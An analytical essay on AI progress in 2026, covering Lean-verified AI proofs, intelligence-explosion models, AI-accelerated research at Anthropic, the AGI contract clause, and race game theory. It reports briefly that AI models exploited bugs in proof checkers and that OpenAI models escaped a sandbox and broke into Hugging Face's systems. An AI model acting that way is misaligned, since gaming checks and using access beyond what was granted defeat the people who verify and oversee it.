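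### Why cheap checking matters

Krishnan and colleagues could make only 24 of their 36 million candidates. Mathematicians can check a proof with much less work if it is written in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to verify every step. Alpöge released his proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the correct statement and that several independent checking programs accepted it. Also on November 20, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, but that readers using AI reported problems within about eight hours of its release.

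When answers are easy to check, developers can train a model by letting it attempt a huge number of problems and rewarding only correct answers. Easy checking also makes a low success rate acceptable. If one attempt in ten works, a lab needs about ten attempts per success. Ten attempts at a proof take computing time, but ten attempts at a drug like rentosertib would require ten trials with about 710 patients in total, and the evidence would still be uncertain.

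The same pattern appears within biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was an early success partly because researchers could check its predictions against known structures. This was easy only because laboratories had spent about fifty years determining those structures. AI may progress more slowly on questions for which nobody has collected such data.

Computer checking has weaknesses too. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls that worry theoretical, but it helped lead him to write a checker with its own proof of correctness. Volunteers used it on the Riemann proof. A valid Lean proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli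 and Hansen that found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

That results are easy to check is probably one of several reasons AI advanced in mathematics before other fields. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and AI companies have invested heavily in it because they see theorem proving as a route to more general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*.

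### Solving problems and understanding them

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using their subject. They argued that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. As 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) reports their reasoning, the solution to a famous problem has usually brought a new idea, which other mathematicians then simplify until students can learn it. If companies use solved problems as a benchmark, they may produce answers faster than anyone can extract the ideas. The medallists also worried about rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work, and about students, who learn to do research by working on problems.

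Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave perhaps the best reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups is thousands of pages long, too much for any one mathematician to fully absorb. Interpreting an AI's proof may take many mathematicians working together, and he doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

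Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that human proofs were often badly written too, and that readers can now ask AI for help when they get stuck. But one of his own stories supports the medallists' view. As a student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but when his advisor asked for the intuition behind it, he had no answer.

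So far the reply works better for some results than for others. O'Donnell and Kintali needed only days to simplify the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Riemann proof has no ordinary paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on "proof digestion", his term for explaining and improving proofs.

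In medicine, a result can be useful before anyone understands it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. But Amodei's forecast also relies on discoveries like CRISPR leading to many others, which is harder if neither people nor AI systems understand why the original discovery works.

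## AI that improves AI, and what a lead would be worth

Most AI research happens on computers, where researchers can often check a result within days. If AI can speed up any science, it should be able to speed up this one. Many people therefore expect the first AGI to matter far more than the second. Its owner could use it to build a better system, use that to build an even better one, and be far ahead by the time a rival reached AGI.

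The mathematician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, made this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", Good wrote, in a line quoted by Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

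Good's argument leaves out how hard each step is. A machine slightly better than its designers might need ten years to find the next small improvement, in which case progress would slow down. The modern version of the argument includes an attempt to measure this difficulty.

### The return to research effort

Eth and Davidson start with AI that can do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to testing new systems. They hold the stock of computer chips constant to find out whether better software alone could drive progress. Software here includes model designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Better software means the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

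The result depends on r, the return to research effort, which is how many times software doubles in quality when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling in quality means the same chips can do twice as much research.

Suppose r is 2. Each doubling of software then takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so it takes only 71% as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last. The workforce has still only doubled, so the work takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes this multiple of the time the previous one took:

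2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates when r is above one, which makes the multiple less than one, and fades when r is below one. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months, which matches Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year.

| Return to research effort (r) | Time for second doubling | Time to 32 times better | Time to about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
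| 2 | 4.2 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 15.5 years | 511 years |

With r at 2, the equations give infinitely good software after about 20.5 months. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to how much a fixed set of chips can do. In a follow-up paper, Davidson and Houlden add this limit to the model, along with the diminishing returns from many researchers working in parallel. They use "explosion" to mean a period of very fast progress that eventually ends. How much an explosion changes depends on how far today's software is from the limit, which nobody knows.

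To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the best programs of 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing power that equally good programs needed in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the total research done in the field doubled every 20 months over the same period, r would be about 1.3. Eth and Davidson conclude from several such comparisons that r is probably above one.

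This would make AI software an unusually productive field. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas in the economy as a whole become harder to find much faster than in AI software, equivalent to an r of one third. The estimate for AI is also rough, because Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, who also had far more computing power each year. If the extra computing power produced much of the progress, the true return to research work is lower.

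### Computing power for experiments

The bottleneck objection also applies to AI research. Researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips, so a million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

In a simple model, research work and computing power matter equally, and the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of each. Ten times as much research work on the same chips then makes progress only 3.2 times as fast, and r must exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. If work and computing power are poorer substitutes than this model assumes, extra researchers soon add almost nothing.

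Eth and Davidson reply that software improvements also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new training method halves the computing power needed to reach a given result, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If the computing power needed per experiment drops as fast as software improves, the threshold in the simple model falls back to 1. They give a similar answer to the objection that training a new model takes months, since more efficient methods can also shorten training runs.

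How well this reply works depends on whether small experiments are enough, and *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that they are. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of one year's public methods and one year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that many of the data improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different data and measuring the results.

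But Patel and Han also think the main benefit of new model designs was to keep very large training runs from breaking down. A lab can discover such problems only by attempting a large run. Patel and Han add that if progress comes mainly from selecting better data, it could stall once labs have made the best use of internet data, unless text written by AI can replace it.

### Pretraining loss

In 2026 the labs began to publish figures relevant to these questions. A lab first trains a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts, and a lower loss is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms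 of such probabilities over a large body of text that the model has not seen.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A lower loss means a model predicts text better. Pachocki argues that tracking this measure is key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes it as a basis for shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce the year's major results in mathematics. These losses are equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

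In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction takes a larger increase in computing power.

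This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. The slow early rate therefore understates how fast AI was improving, which makes the later jump look larger than it was.

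The measurement may be flawed, because OpenAI used a small sample of its own code and, during the period, changed how its models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but grants that it is possible.

Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. This explanation fits the timing of the break, and the loss figures alone can't rule it out. Pachocki does expect AI to contribute more from here, and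 thinks pretraining could see an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics.

### How much of the progress is software

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outside estimates were typically higher.

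Outside estimates of algorithmic progress have also been high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that imply efficiency increases three- or fourfold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate an annual increase of about sixfold.

This supports one premise of the explosion argument, that software can improve quickly without a matching increase in the size of training runs. It is weaker evidence that software could improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic was also adding chips for experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

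### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay that calls for slower development, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive.

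The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They studied internal test scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

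The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Outsiders can't check the central claims, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

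If the pace of AI progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose 60% of earlier progress came from better software and 40% from larger training runs. If total progress doubles while training runs grow at their old rate, software must be improving about 2.7 times as fast. Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be getting about seven times as much done. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times, and she raises the estimate to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

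Cotra's estimate depends heavily on METR's, so the agreement between those numbers is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 2.8 times, before any adjustment for new ideas becoming harder to find. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an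 early-warning threshold.

### A single jump or continuing acceleration

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. A new coding tool might double the pace of progress once, and the pace would then stay at that higher level. In an explosion, the pace would keep rising because each generation of AI would speed up work on the next. The clearest evidence of an explosion would be progress that keeps accelerating without a matching rise in computing power.

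Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that three of four capability measures began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up about a year later, also by a factor of about two, and then seem to have improved at a steady rate. A comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that the speed-up METR measured could be the same gain from reasoning models, reaching Anthropic later.

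This is a serious alternative, although METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist hadn't seen. The public data are also too sparse to distinguish a steady rate from a slowly rising one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The 2026 evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't yet show that the return to research effort is high enough for the process to keep accelerating on its own.

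### How a lead of months could grow

The return to research effort also determines what a lead is worth. If two labs have the same number of chips and one starts the loop from the table three months before the other, then with r at 2, the leader's software is 37% better when the follower starts. By the time the leader's software is about 1,000 times better than when it began, the follower's is only 32 times better. The leader is still three months ahead, but it now has 32 times the follower's research capacity.

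If r is 1, the leader stays 41% ahead forever. If r is 0.5, its initial 50% lead shrinks to less than 2% by the time its software is 32 times better. A small lead is therefore worth a great deal if progress accelerates, but very little if progress slows.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He argued that whether a project gains such a lead depends largely on how long the move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes. If it takes weeks, a project months ahead of its nearest rival will finish before the rival starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

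Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe what a lead might mean between states. Some analysts fear that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The enemy's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could work even against superintelligence. Others expect espionage to end any advantage quickly. Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of such an advantage is dangerous, because it could make a state quicker to attack in a crisis. A country also gains no advantage by building a superintelligence it can't control.

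History gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let one country dominate the others. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not come to dominate the world. It had few bombs at first, and using them against the Soviet Union would have meant another enormous war. A superintelligence might offer less destructive ways to use a lead, such as disabling a rival's computer networks. But factories, weapons and robots would still take time to build, and rivals could respond in the meantime.

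### How quickly rivals catch up

So far, leads in AI have been short. OpenAI moved ahead with its reasoning models in 2024, but Anthropic has progressed faster since late 2025 and taken the lead, according to nostalgebraist. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have also stayed close. DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after that model's release, according to SemiAnalysis. By then OpenAI had opened a new gap with o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index.

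Rivals catch up because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and because a successful product shows everyone else that an approach works. SemiAnalysis notes that every major lab was publishing research on reasoning methods by the middle of 2024, before o1-preview appeared.

A rival can also copy a model's behaviour through distillation, by collecting the model's answers to many questions and training its own model to produce similar ones. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Distillation is cheap because the first lab has already worked out how to produce good answers. But the copy is usually less capable than the original, and the rival doesn't learn the methods it would need to build the next model by itself.

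Distillation also requires access to the outputs. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to make copying harder. A lab could go further and use its best model only for its own research, leaving rivals no outputs to learn from. Companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell, so comparisons of public models can understate the leader's advantage. Labs also guard their research methods. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

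The four-month lag is therefore good evidence that a lead in public products doesn't last, but weaker evidence about a lab that keeps an automated research system to itself. A constant lag also matters more as progress speeds up. Epoch AI's four months now equals about 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were twice as fast, four months would equal about 16 points. In the worked example with r at 2, a lab four months behind would have improved its software only about 20-fold when the leader reached 1,000-fold.

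## Whether AGI is a threshold at all

A lead of a few months is most valuable if something changes abruptly when the leader reaches AGI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anything would. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event", meaning that it would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to do anything they shouldn't already have been doing.

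Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody who watched the first test could doubt that the bomb worked, and it affected the war within weeks. They don't expect AGI to be clearly recognizable when it is built or to have an immediate effect.

### The case against a milestone

People who doubt that AGI is a threshold first point out that there is no test for it. Some definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, are based on an AI system's effects, which depend on the world as much as on the system. For example, whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. Other definitions are based on how a system works inside, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which is hard to check. Most definitions rely on benchmark scores, which developers can often raise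 without making the system more useful.

The objection to benchmarks also applies to the tests that Hendrycks and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed, but it shows only that such tests are imperfect. Medical licensing exams have the same weakness and are still useful.

Kapoor and Narayanan also see no level of ability at which people would lose control of AI. They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what it is in a position to change), and say Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes the two. Proving theorems is a capability, but a system can order materials or direct experiments only if someone gives it the means. People can refuse to do so, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to have strong business reasons to keep AI under supervision.

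An incident in 2026 makes the separation between capability and power look less secure. According to Fried, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had meant to give them that access. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that OpenAI should have built a better sandbox, but building one gets harder as models get better at hacking, so power depends partly on capability.

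Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's case concerns adoption. Early factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The bigger gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because companies must develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments must write new laws. They had set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) clarifies that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

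Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to countries. They expect inventions to spread quickly, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to work on AI, and they expect the advantage to go to the country that uses AI most widely. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind in building models, but that China was much further behind in cloud computing, digitization and workforce training. American limits on chip exports might delay Chinese developers by a few months, which would matter little if adoption takes decades. They leave military AI out of this analysis. That is a large omission from an argument about the world order, because an army may be able to adopt a new weapon much faster than an economy can reorganize.

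The evidence on adoption in 2026 is mixed. Businesses are buying AI quickly, as Anthropic's revenue shows. But although programmers are writing much more code with AI, this has led to a much smaller increase in released software, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict.

Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" did not require any regulator to act. The American review of the model was voluntary and Europe had no check before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. A narrower finding did change the release. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company therefore limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It could act on that rating because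 the rating, unlike the term "AGI", describes a particular danger.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan now accept

In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan called even a long-term transformation of the economy uncertain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. In November 2026 the three founded STABL, a nonprofit that will study AI progress and what slows its effects.

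They also say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. This is a smaller change than it may seem, because in the 2025 essay they already admitted that AI research done by AI might have some abrupt effects, and asked for early warning systems. Their view of adoption has barely changed. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the pace of adoption more than AI's capabilities do.

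Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence against full automation of research in 2026. It is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, because AI can save researchers a lot of time while people still choose the questions.

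Their plans could also weaken their forecast. Having observed that clinical trials are slow, they now also ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation. If reforms like this succeed, AI's effects could arrive sooner than the history of electricity suggests.

### Where a threshold might be

Even if AGI is too broad to be a threshold, a single ability might be one, most obviously the ability to automate AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a company could have AGI without recursive self-improvement, or recursive self-improvement without AGI. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not delay automated AI research much, because a lab can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. Siegler argues that OpenAI's use of older models to help supervise Astra's training could matter far more than any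 declaration of AGI. By October 2025, Altman too preferred to talk about the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 instead of defining AGI, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*.

This threshold may also be blurred, since AI is taking over research work a piece at a time. What happens after a lab crosses it depends on how much progress additional research effort produces, which is still uncertain.

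Smooth progress can also have sudden effects. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish less than 1% of such jobs. A system that is right 99% of the time will finish 37%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. A company might ignore the first two systems and then hand most of the work to the third.

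Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably answer that this point will come at very different times in different jobs, so the economy as a whole could change gradually even if individual occupations change fast. Their answer is less convincing for harmful uses, because a criminal with a model that is suddenly good enough at hacking doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.

A vague boundary can still mark a real difference. No single day turns a child into an adult, but adults and children differ in ways that matter. AGI could be similar, with some systems clearly below it, some clearly above, and years of argument about those in between. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that people might be able to identify AGI in retrospect, but that doesn't help someone who must decide what to do now. Laws define adulthood by something everyone can measure, such as an eighteenth birthday, and Microsoft and OpenAI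 spent almost seven years looking for an equivalent for AGI.

### The contract that depended on AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In return, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). Fortune (2019) also described the deal as covering technology "short of A.G.I." AGI itself would stay with OpenAI, whose mission was to make it benefit everyone.

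Microsoft and OpenAI needed to know what counted as AGI, but OpenAI was using more than one description. Its announcement described a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The contract, like the Charter, defined AGI by economically valuable work, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. That article appeared when the contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

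VentureBeat reported that OpenAI let its nonprofit board, which then had six members, decide whether the company had reached AGI. Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from later technology. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI by itself, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. So OpenAI had something to gain from declaring AGI early and could do it alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried it would.

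A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison (2026) quotes this account from The Information in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Information based its report on documents that OpenAI had given investors, and the agreement itself had not been made public.

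Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on competition as well as capability. A highly capable system might never count as AGI if rivals matched it and drove its price down, while a less capable one without competitors could. Because the test was whether OpenAI's systems *could* earn the money, someone would still have had to judge a profit forecast. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

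Evidence from the trial included a January 2023 Microsoft memo that set the company's target return at $92 billion, growing by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, according to California Insider. That is close to the reported $100 billion AGI threshold, though this doesn't prove a connection. If the companies did tie the threshold to a return like this one, the threshold would double in under four years without any change in AI.

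In late 2024 OpenAI was considering dropping the clause to raise more money, according to a Financial Times report described by Data Center Dynamics. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft kept the clause but added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. On February 27, 2026, the two companies jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that no longer mentioned AGI.

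| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not stated in the announcement |

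The 2032 date was already in the October deal. The April terms removed AGI from the other terms, making the payments "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and Brockman later confirmed this.

This history supports the claim that nobody has an agreed test for AGI. The two companies had billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to find one, but they settled on fixed dates instead. The history is weaker evidence that a workable test is impossible, because the panel never had to rule on a real case and the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell its products through any cloud provider.

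The episode also shows that a declaration of AGI matters whenever people have attached consequences to it. Had the October terms still been in force, a formal declaration that Astra was AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended both Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Those terms no longer applied by September, so Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without putting either at risk.

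### A race needs only a belief

People can race for a prize that doesn't exist. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was far from having one, but by then the United States had spent years racing against it.

Many powerful people believe in a first-mover prize for AI. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins ‘super intelligence’, wins". Even a weak belief in such a prize can give a company reason to race. Suppose a company thinks there is only a 10% chance that arriving first brings an extra $1 trillion, and that racing would raise its own chance of being first by 20 percentage points. Racing then has an expected value of 10% × 20% × $1 trillion, or $20 billion.

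The belief that AGI is a threshold can also create some of the rewards of leading the race to build it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a company with a reputation for leading in AI may find it easier to win customers and hire talent, and that AI companies' valuations may depend partly on their promises of AGI. A chief executive who doubts that AGI is a threshold may therefore still race because investors and rivals believe it is.

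It still matters whether competitors are right that AGI is a threshold. If they are, a company that holds back could lose a great deal. If they are wrong, they are taking risks for nothing, and convincing them of that could slow them down. But labs decide how much safety testing to do before anyone knows whether AGI is a threshold, so a race can weaken safety even if AGI turns out not to be one.

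## How a prize for arriving first weakens safety in formal models

How much a company gains from careful testing depends partly on whether its rivals are careful too. Economists study such choices with game theory, which lists each player's options and rewards and looks for Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices in which no player could do better by changing its own choice alone. Researchers have modeled the race to AGI this way since at least 2013. Nobody can yet measure the prize for arriving first or the danger, so the numbers in these models are examples or guesses. The models are more useful for working out which assumptions make a race dangerous, and which remedies would help if those assumptions hold.

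### A choice between racing and care

Suppose two equally able companies each choose once between developing AGI carefully and racing. The first to finish earns 100 and the other earns 20. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one races, it has a 70% chance. Racing also makes AGI more dangerous, so if at least one company races, the expected damage costs each company 10, whichever finishes first. The table shows each company's expected earnings, with company A's figure first.

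| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| A races | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If B is careful, A earns 66 by racing and 60 by being careful. If B races, A earns 50 by racing and only 34 by being careful. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 50 when each would have earned 60 if both had been careful.

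The game changes if the danger costs each company 30 instead of 10.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| A races | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

A now does better by being careful if B is careful, but still does better by racing if B races. This is a coordination game, in which the outcome is stable if both companies are careful or if both race, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

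Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out this game for two countries, but the arithmetic is the same for companies. They show that it is a prisoner's dilemma when:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Here A is the reward for finishing first, B is the reward for finishing second, x is a careful player's chance of beating a racing one, and c is the shared cost of the danger. The left side is a player's expected gain from racing against a careful rival. In the example it is 0.2 × 80, or 16, so the game changes when c exceeds 16.

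Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing company is enough to create the full danger. If its rival races, a company that stays careful therefore suffers the same damage as if it had raced, and is less likely to win. Racing would still be the better response even if the damage were set at 1,000.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Their position fits both tables, since mutual care beats mutual racing in each. Their statements don't show whether either would keep to a pause if he could gain by secretly breaking it.

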